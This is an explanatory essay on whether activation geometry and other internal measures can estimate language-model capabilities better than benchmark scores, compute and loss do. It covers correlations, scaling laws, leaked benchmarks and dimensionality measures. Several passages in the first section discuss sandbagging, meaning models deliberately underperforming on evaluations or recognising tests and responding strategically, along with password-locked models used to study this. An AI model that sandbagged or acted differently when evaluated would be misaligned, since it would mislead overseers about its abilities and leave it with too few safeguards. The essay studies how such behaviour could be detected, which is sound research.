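# Can the internal representations of AI models predict their capabilities better than benchmarks do?

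## The proposal and the tests it must pass

Evaluators compare AI models by scoring their outputs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most public claims about the ability of a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text) rest on these scores. Some researchers instead run text through a model, record the numbers it computes while producing an output, and look for patterns in those numbers that correlate with ability. If this worked well enough, an evaluator could estimate what a model can do without grading anything it writes.

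### Scores and capabilities

A model's capability is what it can do after full elicitation, which is whatever prompting, training or other work brings out its best performance. A benchmark score describes only the model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, such as 80 correct answers out of 100 algebra questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 text from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

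Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats capability as a construct, a quantity that researchers can't measure directly and must infer from indicators, as psychologists infer openness to experience from survey answers. Benchmark scores are noisy indicators. Answer keys contain mistakes, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score drastically. Scores also depend on how the model is prompted. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that without effective elicitation an evaluation can badly overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

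Evaluators want a non-behavioral measure of capability, a number computed from a model's weights or activations without scoring its answers, mainly because two problems distort test scores. Test questions leak into training data, so a model can score well from memory. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which makes its score understate its capability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a sandbagging model could reach the public with too few. This worry has some basis. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that frontier models can already tell evaluations from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

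### Activations and representations

A language model consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, and the list that it computes for a given input is its activation. (Strictly, the model splits text into word pieces and computes one list for each piece. Researchers who want a single list per sentence often take the last one or average them all.) Suppose, to keep things small, that a layer computed only two numbers per sentence:

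| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| The cat slept on the mat. | (1, 5) |
| A kitten dozed on the rug. | (2, 5) |
| Interest rates rose in March. | (6, 1) |
| The central bank raised rates. | (6, 2) |

Each sentence is now a point on a plane. The two cat sentences are 1 unit apart, as are the two about interest rates, while each cat sentence is at least 5 units from both sentences about rates. This arrangement of points is the layer's representation of the sentences. The distances matter more than the coordinates, because rotating all four points together changes every coordinate but leaves the distances between them the same.

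The points also lie close to a slanting line. About 98.5 percent of their variance is along it, so one number per sentence would describe them almost as well as two. Something similar happens in real models on a much larger scale. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) examines models in which a layer's activation has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but 5 to 38 coordinates are often enough to describe the surface on which the activations lie.

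Researchers measure such arrangements in several ways. Some measures count the directions in which the points vary. Others check whether the position of a phrase follows from the positions of its parts, or compare the distances between points in one model with those in another model or in recordings of human brain activity. Researchers also train small models, called probes, that use the activations to predict some property, such as whether the main model will answer correctly.

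Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues make the proposal explicit in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026). They fed 100 general-purpose prompts, with no answer key, to eight open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion weights. For each model, they measured how uncertain its most confident next-word predictions were and made two approximate counts of the directions its activations used in the last layer. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored similarly on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, but Qwen's activations occupied a much more compact space. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that the two models reach their answers by different strategies, and they recommend reporting such profiles alongside benchmark scores. They may be right about the strategies, but two networks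 can differ internally in many ways that don't affect what they can do, so an evaluator needs some reason to think that this difference does.

### Four tests for an internal measure

To be useful as an estimate of capability, an internal measure must:

1. track capability in models that its designers did not use to fit it;
2. add something to training loss (the model's error at predicting text), model size and existing scores;
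3. show which capability a model has;
4. stay accurate when the model holds back.

Studies usually report tracking as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Correlations tend to make predictions seem more accurate than they are. If an internal measure has a correlation of 0.66 with a score, the best straight-line prediction of that score has a typical error of √(1 − 0.66²), or about 0.75 standard deviations. Guessing the average score for every model would give a typical error of 1 standard deviation, so the measure reduces the error by only a quarter. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error falls from 15 points to about 11.

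An observed correlation of 0.66 may be far from the true one, because studies in this field often use only 8 to 20 models. With 20 independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, so the true reduction in error could be anywhere from 5 percent to nearly half. With 8 models, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.93, which includes zero. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, correlated three internal metrics with three benchmarks across eight models. All nine correlations were negative, meaning that models with lower uncertainty and more compact activations tended to score higher, and seven were between −0.65 and −0.75. Only one was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and that was before any adjustment for running nine tests.

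The models in such a sample are not independent either. Five of those eight are Qwen models, two are LLaMA and one is Mistral, and models from one family tend to share a design, training data and much of the training recipe. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, scanned 58 open-weight models from 14 families and found that family accounts for about half the variance in one internal measure, the unevenness of dimensionality from layer to layer. If one family combines compact activations with good training data, its members will cluster at one end of the chart, and that single coincidence can produce a strong correlation. For a related reason, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, resample whole families rather than single models when they compute confidence intervals for benchmark correlations. Kearns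 adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, so even a large collection of released models may not be representative of the models companies train.

Held-out prediction is a better check than correlation within one sample. Researchers fit a formula on some models, freeze it, and predict the capability of others, preferably from families not used in the fitting. They must also freeze choices such as which layer to read and how long the prompts should be. Chakraborty and colleagues report a correlation of −0.79 between accuracy and uncertainty on an ambiguous-sentence task they designed, using one schedule of prompt lengths. With three other schedules, the correlation was −0.44, −0.60 and −0.87. Anyone who chose the schedule after seeing the scores could report a stronger relation than would hold on new models.

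An internal measure that predicts capabilities well may still add nothing to what benchmark scores already predict. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) predicted how 96 configurations of frontier models scored on four "economic" benchmarks, which stand in for paid professional work and multi-step tool use, from their scores on the other benchmarks in the set. A plain average of those other scores explained 77 percent of the variance in held-out data, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. An internal measure that correlates at 0.66 with its target explains 44 percent of the variance. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but it gives an idea of how well a simple baseline can already predict. The internal measure has to improve the prediction when evaluators add it to such a baseline.

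Partial correlation is a quick way to look for this. It removes from both quantities whatever a third one predicts, usually model size, and correlates what is left. Let *a* be the correlation between measure and score, *b* the correlation between measure and size, and *c* the correlation between score and size. The partial correlation is then

(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

If *a* is 0.66 and both the measure and the score correlate at 0.8 with size, the result is 0.02 / 0.36, or about 0.06. Chakraborty and colleagues found a milder case of this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods. Their uncertainty metric correlated with accuracy at −0.80, but at −0.29 once they controlled for size, which with eight models is indistinguishable from zero. The metric may therefore give an evaluator little information beyond the parameter count, which is public for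 open-weight models. The original correlation is still not spurious, since larger models are more capable on the whole. Release date also needs to be controlled for, because in Zhu's data it accounts for about half the variance in the main factor behind the scores.

A measure could pass these checks and still reflect only a model's general ability, while evaluators often need to know about a specific skill, such as computer intrusion. Social scientists ask for convergent and discriminant validity. Two tests of mathematics should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a test of geography. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with different purported subjects often rank models as similarly as benchmarks with the same subject do. An internal measure that correlates with a reasoning benchmark will therefore probably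 correlate with a knowledge benchmark too, and its designers cannot claim to have measured reasoning unless they show that the correlation with the reasoning benchmark is stronger. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that anyone who infers a hidden capability from test scores also needs a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others, and data that sample what the theory describes. By the same reasoning, someone who infers mathematical skill from the number of directions in a layer needs to explain why the two should be related.

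A measure that ignores a model's answers can still fail the requirement about holding back, because the activations it uses come from the same network that produces those answers. Training a model to underperform changes its weights, and a model that treats a prompt as a test may process it differently from the start. Researchers have to test whether the estimate stays the same when the same model switches between full effort and deliberate failure.

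### What to check the measure against

All of this requires some way of knowing a model's true capability, and most studies use benchmark scores. For example, *Geometry of Decision Making* compares the dimension of the last layer's activations with accuracy on standard tasks. It finds that more accurate models tend to have lower dimension (a correlation of −0.71 on AG News, a news classification task) and calls dimension a "weak proxy" for a model's ability to generalize. Desai and colleagues point out that few if any benchmarks have been properly validated, so a researcher who checks a new benchmark against an old one may be relying on an invalid measure.

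The problem is worse for the claim that internal measures can do better than benchmarks. Suppose an internal measure agrees with a benchmark on every model except one, which scores high on the benchmark and low on the measure. The model may have memorized leaked answers, in which case the measure is right, or the measure may be wrong. A study that judges the measure by the benchmark will count the disagreement as the measure's error either way. The best result a measure can achieve in such a study is to match the benchmark exactly, including any scores inflated by leaked questions.

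A fair comparison needs an independent target, which could be performance after full elicitation. Taylor and colleagues worked with password-locked models, which developers train to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. Supplying the password reveals the model's hidden ability. A measure taken without the password beats the benchmark if it predicts performance with the password better than the locked score does. If a model has no known password, evaluators can train it on correct demonstrations and measure how much its performance improves. Training on a single demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model that Taylor and colleagues studied. It also raised the scores of some benign models, so improvement after training does not by itself prove that a model was sandbagging.

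Researchers could also use internal measures to predict later performance, such as results on tests not yet written, or to predict success on real work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "predictive criterion validity" for whether a score predicts performance in deployment, and Zhu concedes that statistical tests within a leaderboard do not settle this for the economic benchmarks. Such data is far harder to collect than benchmark scores, which is presumably why so few studies of internal measures use it.

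Researchers still need to test behavior. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) argues for confirming that a model can do a task before studying the geometry of that task, because the activations of a model that cannot do it yield noise, which is easy to mistake for complex structure. Evaluators who suspect sandbagging, however, want to read the internals because they distrust the behavior. Researchers could reconcile these positions by first establishing a measure on models whose abilities they know and then applying it to models whose abilities they do not. But the models whose internals outsiders can examine are mostly small open-weight ones, and the measure would also have to work on the much stronger closed models that evaluators most want to check.

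## What benchmark scores, training loss and compute already predict

Evaluators can already estimate a good deal about a model without reading its activations, so an internal measure is useful only if it improves on those estimates. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, predicts how well a model will predict text. Models that predict text with less error tend to be more accurate on many tasks, and a model's scores on a few benchmarks predict its scores on others.

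### From compute to loss to accuracy

Training loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 14 percent (e⁻²). Researchers usually compute the loss on text they kept out of training.

Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more compute, provided that they enlarge the model and its training data in step. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which compares ways of preparing web text for training, fits a common form of this scaling law:

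*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is compute, *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The law is an empirical fit, although several proposed theories derive α from how networks represent data.

A second curve turns loss into accuracy. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) follows the method that Meta used for Llama 3 and fits a separate sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to each benchmark. For a multiple-choice test it can take the form

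accuracy = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *m*))),

where *g* is the score from guessing, *m* is the loss at which the model is halfway between guessing and perfection, and *k* is the steepness. Take some invented constants: *E* = 1.6, *A* = 1 and α = 0.15, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations, and a four-option test with *g* = 0.25, *m* = 2.2 and *k* = 10.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Accuracy |
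|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.60 | 26% |
| 10²² | 2.31 | 44% |
| 10²³ | 2.10 | 80% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.95 | 94% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.85 | 98% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29 percent of the loss above the floor. Accuracy starts near chance, gains 36 points between 10²² and 10²³, and then flattens. A developer who had trained only the two smallest models would have to estimate *m* and *k* from scores of 26 and 44 percent, and a small error in either estimate would make the forecast badly wrong.

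The method also assumes that average loss is enough to predict every task and that the relation is logistic, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. Both assumptions often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved along a simple, predictable curve. As loss improved, accuracy on some other tasks fell, rose and then fell, or showed no trend. The 39 percent is a strict count because it excludes tasks on which accuracy stays flat and then rises sharply, which a sigmoid can describe in hindsight. But nobody can reliably extrapolate such a curve from its flat part, so a fit made after the rise is little help to a forecaster.

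The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama corpus did better than models trained on another corpus, C4, at the same loss on C4 text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better at the same loss. Results on the same task can also differ between studies. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose steadily in one study's set of models but went up and down in another's, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options.

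Comparing models by loss is safer when they were trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when models are trained on one fixed corpus, their performance on each task follows a single, possibly noisy, curve against loss, whatever their size and even when their architecture varies at random. The curve may have an odd shape, but models with equal loss have similar capabilities. If two such models have very different activation geometry, that difference probably has little to do with what they can do, so such pairs would be a hard test for an internal measure.

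Released models rarely share a corpus, and developers train them further after the initial run on raw text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the scores that models can reach after that further training, given the compute used in the initial run. They fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. This percentile is closer to fully elicited capability than the average score is. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve reaches 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 54 percent on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark.

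Zhang and colleagues then checked whether sigmoid curves fitted to one period's models held for the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit, presumably because training methods improved, so predictions from compute alone underestimate them. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid missed its intended coverage by 2.2 points and a flat limit that ignored compute missed by 3.6, so compute helps, but the flat limit does better than one might expect.

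### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

Benchmark scores can replace compute as a measure of scale. The standard example is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97 percent.

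The first component is roughly an overall score, since it gives every benchmark a positive weight, from 0.55 for GSM8K (school mathematics) down to 0.08 for TruthfulQA. Within each family it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9. However, some families contain only a few models (Llama-2 has three), which makes a high R² easier to get. The slopes differ a lot between families. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.52 to the first component for Llama-2 but only 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta. Even so, the same few components seem to describe the abilities of all the families.

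Ruan and colleagues predicted models' scores on a new task by passing a weighted sum of the three components through a sigmoid. They fitted this formula on weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, including some released after they had published their predictions. The table shows the root mean squared error on the stronger models, in percentage points.

| Held-out task | Predicting from training compute | Predicting from three benchmark components |
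|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Persian question answering | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The compute baseline is somewhat weak here because it counts an operation used to train OPT the same as one used to train Llama-2. Still, the benchmark components have the practical advantage of working for closed models whose compute is secret. From weaker models' scores, Ruan and colleagues predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of multi-step tasks, with a typical error of about 1.5 points. Two test models are very few, but the result suggests that scores on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks can help predict performance on more complex work. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, had the largest weight in the AgentBench prediction.

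### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The four tasks in the table come from Wei and colleagues' 2022 list of "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger models seem to acquire abruptly. According to Kearns, accuracy on a modular arithmetic task starts to climb only after about 10²² training operations. If these jumps are real, forecasts from small models will fail for the very abilities that surprise evaluators.

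Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can create sudden jumps in benchmark scores. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent. Partial credit for each digit would show steady progress. Lourie and colleagues accept that a different metric removes some jumps, but they cite later work in which others persist.

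Ruan and colleagues also blame a shortage of data points for apparent leaps in scores. Their fitted curve for word unscrambling is σ(2.00*x* − 6.11), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Here *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, in units of 10²¹ operations, that a Llama-2 model would need to match the ability of the model being tested. The smallest Llama-2 model used 8.4 × 10²² operations, which gives *x* = 1.92 and a predicted score of 9 percent. The curve gives 43 percent with ten times the compute and 85 percent with a hundred times. Someone who tested only a few models, widely spaced in compute, would see a leap.

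So at least some of the famous jumps are steep but smooth, and evaluators can predict them to within about 10 points if they have models that already score slightly above chance. An internal measure would be valuable if it changed while accuracy was still at chance, but it would have to compete with a simpler measure, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer gets the highest probability, which is one reason it is harder to forecast than loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that forecasts loss on the correct answer from scale, then accuracy from that loss, using only about 1 percent of the target model's compute.

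### One dimension dominates the scores

Later analyses find a dominant dimension in newer and broader data. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the same kind of analysis to the scores behind its 39-benchmark capability index, leaving out benchmarks created before 2023. The first component explains about half the variance, and its weights are positive and fairly even. That share is lower than the 80 percent Ruan and colleagues found, which is unsurprising because the collection also covers video, games and operating a computer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explains 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Zhu's leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, the first component explains 79 percent.

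Some evidence, from a small number of models, suggests that the dimension explains less of the variation in scores than it used to. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked four benchmarks over time and found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 percent among eight models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among four models after reasoning models arrived. Zhu's later and much larger sample shows no such drop.

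The second component in Epoch AI's data is only borderline significant compared with random data of the same shape. Models score high on it if they do well at agentic tasks, such as operating software, but badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. It probably reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agentic coding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses nearly the same data to give each model a single capability number, also warns that a model can lead in coding and trail in another domain.

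Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may pay to improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Claudiness is weak evidence for the second explanation, since Claude is strong at coding but not exceptional at mathematics.

If one underlying ability produces the general score, researchers might hope to find signs of it in the activations. If developers instead pay to improve many abilities separately, an internal measure that correlates with the general score may only reflect how much money and data went into the model. In either case, the general score is easier to predict than the specific strengths it misses, so an internal measure has more room to contribute on those strengths.

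### Separating capability from size

The dominant dimension could also be a proxy for model size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, comparing three ways to infer capabilities from scores. A latent factor model, a method used in psychology, treats each score as a mix of hidden capabilities plus an error specific to that test. Observational scaling laws use principal components, which have no term for such errors, so a badly worded question can distort the capability estimate. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model keeps the error terms, lets model size influence the capabilities, and maps the capabilities to scores through a logistic curve.

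The ordinary factor model produced one factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tests share, and this factor correlated with model size (R² = 0.47). The structured model instead produced three sizable factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was largely an illusion created by ignoring size. But in Kearns's own results, a version with the logistic curve and no information about size produced almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The general factor therefore seems to have broken up mostly because of the logistic curve, although adding size did improve the balance between fit and simplicity.

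Kearns withheld each subtask in turn, fitted the models on the lowest 80 percent of its scores and predicted the top 20 percent. Mean squared error, on a logistic scale, averaged 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using observational scaling laws and 1.16 using structured capabilities. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it comes from a single subtask, on ordering events in time. The structured model may well be the better description, and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) develops a similar idea that also allows for differences between model families. But the large and dependable gain comes from using any other test scores, which cuts the error of a size-only forecast by more than half.

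### Leaked and worn-out benchmarks

These predictions assume that benchmark scores measure roughly what they appear to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a counterexample. Its test lets a base model (one that has had only the initial training on text) keep writing after it answers a benchmark question, and checks whether it produces other questions and answers from the same benchmark. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a typo, and 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a science quiz.

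Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models. Two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, but the original ranking is clearly unreliable.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models' scores on original questions with their scores on paraphrases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. Leaks had raised most models' scores by similar amounts, so their order barely changed. However, these models belong to the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the result depends on leaks being fairly even across models, whereas they are extremely uneven in the ERNIE comparison.

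An internal measure might help to expose models that have memorized test questions, but paraphrasing the questions is an easy way to do it. Xiao and Cheng tested their method on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking when paraphrases replaced the originals. Paraphrasing fails if the paraphrases have also leaked into the training data, but newly written questions caught that case too. Anyone proposing to detect memorization from activations should show that it works better than rewriting the questions.

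Benchmarks also become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks had reached this point, older ones more often. The practical maximum can be well below 100 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software tasks, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the problem partly to contamination and partly to faulty tests. OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, about 28 percent of the total, and found that at least 59 percent of those, or roughly one task in six across the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30 percent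 of the tasks there are broken as well.

If ten models all score between 90 and 93 percent, most of the differences between them may be noise, and even a perfect measure of capability would correlate poorly with the scores. Researchers testing internal measures therefore need targets on which the models still differ.

### A baseline for internal measures

A fair test of internal representations should compare them with three predictors that are easy to obtain. The first is the logarithm of training compute, which researchers can estimate for many open models at six operations per weight per token of training text. The second is loss on a common set of texts. Studies that record a model's activations should include it because the same run can produce both. Researchers have already compared loss with effective rank, which measures roughly how many directions a model's representations use, in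 108 trained models. The third is a handful of benchmark scores, preferably on fresh questions and on tests that are not yet saturated. For closed models, whose compute and training data are usually secret, release date can replace compute.

Zhu's results show how strong a baseline internal representations would have to beat. Release timing and scale explained 46 percent of the variance in held-out scores on economic benchmarks, while a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77 percent. Summarizing those other benchmarks with three factors instead of one average raised the figure to 81 percent, and adding timing and scale brought no further gain. The 81 percent probably overstates how well this baseline would predict a truly new kind of task, because when Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors.

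In Zhu's data, these predictors leave only about 19 percent of the variance unexplained, and some of that is noise. If an internal measure explained half of that 19 percent, the typical error would fall substantially, from about 0.44 to 0.31 standard deviations.

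## Dimensionality of representations as a measure of capability

The simplest internal measures count the independent directions in which a layer's activations vary across inputs. This takes little compute and requires no answer key. A higher count could indicate a more capable model, because the model may preserve more distinctions between its inputs, but so could a lower count, because the model may have discarded what doesn't matter. Researchers have found support for both ideas, sometimes in the same models.

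### From activations to eigenvalues

A researcher chooses a layer and a set of inputs, say 2,000 sentences. The researcher runs each sentence through the model and records the layer's activation, often only at the last word piece. If the layer computes 4,096 numbers, the result is a table with 2,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The researcher then subtracts each column's average so that the table contains only differences between sentences.

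The next step is to compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of columns varies together. If *Z* is the centered table and *m* is the number of inputs, the matrix is *Z*ᵀ*Z* / (*m* − 1). Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along one of them. The first eigenvector is the direction in which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For the four sentences about cats and interest rates, the eigenvalues are 11 and about 0.17, which is why one number described each sentence almost as well as two.

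The measured dimension depends on the number and length of the input texts. A table with *m* rows has at most *m* − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so 100 sentences can reveal at most 99 directions, however many the model uses. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the number of directions in use rose steadily with context length in all eight of their models. Two studies that feed different texts to the same model can therefore report quite different dimensions.

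### Counting dimensions

Suppose the covariance matrix of a layer's activations has eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1. Its rank is 4 because all four directions have some variance, but the first direction accounts for half of the total. Researchers use several measures of dimensionality that give less weight to directions with little variance.

Effective rank is calculated from each eigenvalue's share of their sum. Here the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is 1.213, so the effective rank is e^1.213, or about 3.36. Four equal eigenvalues would give exactly 4, and a single nonzero one would give 1.

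The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

(4 + 2 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 64 / 22 ≈ 2.91.

It has the same extremes as effective rank, but squaring makes the largest eigenvalues count for more, so the result here is lower.

The spectral decay exponent describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. If the *i*-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to *i*^(−α), then α is the exponent, and a larger α means that the variance is more concentrated. With α = 1, a first eigenvalue of 4 would lead to the series 4, 2, 1.33, 1, which is close to the example. (A straight-line fit to the logarithms gives 1.08, though nobody should fit a power law to four points.)

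Researchers use the term "effective rank" for measures of different objects, which causes some confusion. Chakraborty and colleagues compute it from the eigenvalues of the activation covariance, as above. RankMe, a measure designed for image models, uses the singular values of the activation table, which for a centered table are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. For the same example, RankMe gives 3.83 instead of 3.36. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula mainly to the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activation into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary. That version needs no inputs, because it describes the model's weights and not its representation of any sentences.

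All of these measures count straight directions, and a curved shape can extend in many of them. For example, the points on a helical wire with a radius of 1, a height of 2.45 and ten turns vary about equally in all three directions of space, so the wire's participation ratio and effective rank are both almost 3. But its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any point on it.

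Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighboring points. TwoNN, a common estimator, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor by its distance to the nearest. If the points are scattered randomly with roughly even density, the share of points for which this ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−*d*), where *d* is the intrinsic dimension. The ratio should exceed 2 for half of the points on a curve, a quarter of those on a surface, and one in 32 in a five-dimensional space. Researchers measure the ratios and solve for *d*. GRIDE, a later estimator, uses more distant neighbors, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

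TwoNN assumes that points are placed randomly, and its estimate can be wrong when they are not. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) placed up to 200 points at even intervals along a helix. Almost every point then has two nearest neighbors at the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1. As points were added, the TwoNN estimate kept growing instead of settling at 1, the dimension of the helix.

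### Evidence from image classifiers

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) reports one of the strongest positive results, based on 52 published networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The networks come from 13 architecture families, have 1.2 million to 306 million weights, and classify 58 to 86 percent of photographs correctly. Yadav ran 2,000 images through each network and calculated the participation ratio of every layer.

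Networks with a higher participation ratio in the last layer tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.50 when Yadav measured the activations on ImageNet images and 0.64 on images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Controlling for the number of weights raised the correlations to 0.67 and 0.75, so the participation ratio contains information about accuracy that model size does not. Adding it to a prediction of accuracy based on size would cut the typical error by about a quarter when measured on ImageNet images and a third on CIFAR-10 images.

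Size is a weak control for this collection, though. The number of layers correlates with ImageNet accuracy at 0.64, or 0.61 after controlling for size, and Yadav's partial correlations control for neither the number of layers nor the architecture family. Both SqueezeNet models score about 58 percent, while the four ConvNeXt models score between 82.5 and 85.8. A newer family may combine a better training recipe with more layers and a higher output dimension. The 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.75 would run from 0.59 to 0.85 if the 52 networks counted as independent observations, but from about 0.30 to 0.92 if each family counted as a single observation.

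Yadav's second measure, total compression, is the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's dimension to the first layer's. It correlates with ImageNet accuracy at −0.65, so the dimension tends to shrink more in accurate networks. This seems to conflict with the first result, since a higher output dimension means less shrinkage. Both can hold only if accurate networks also have a much higher dimension in their first layer. The width and type of the first layer are design choices, so compression may partly identify which architecture a network has.

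In text models, a higher output dimension went with lower accuracy, the reverse of the pattern in image classifiers. Yadav fine-tuned eight encoders (models such as BERT that represent a text but do not continue it) to label film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy correlated with output dimension at −0.96, or −0.90 after controlling for size. BERT-tiny had a dimension of 4.43 and an accuracy of 83.5 percent, while ELECTRA-base had a dimension of 1.27 and an accuracy of 95.3 percent. Four encoders on a three-class task showed the same pattern (−0.94). Yadav presents these results as evidence that the measure works across domains, but anyone who relied on the image results to rank the text encoders would have ranked them almost exactly backwards.

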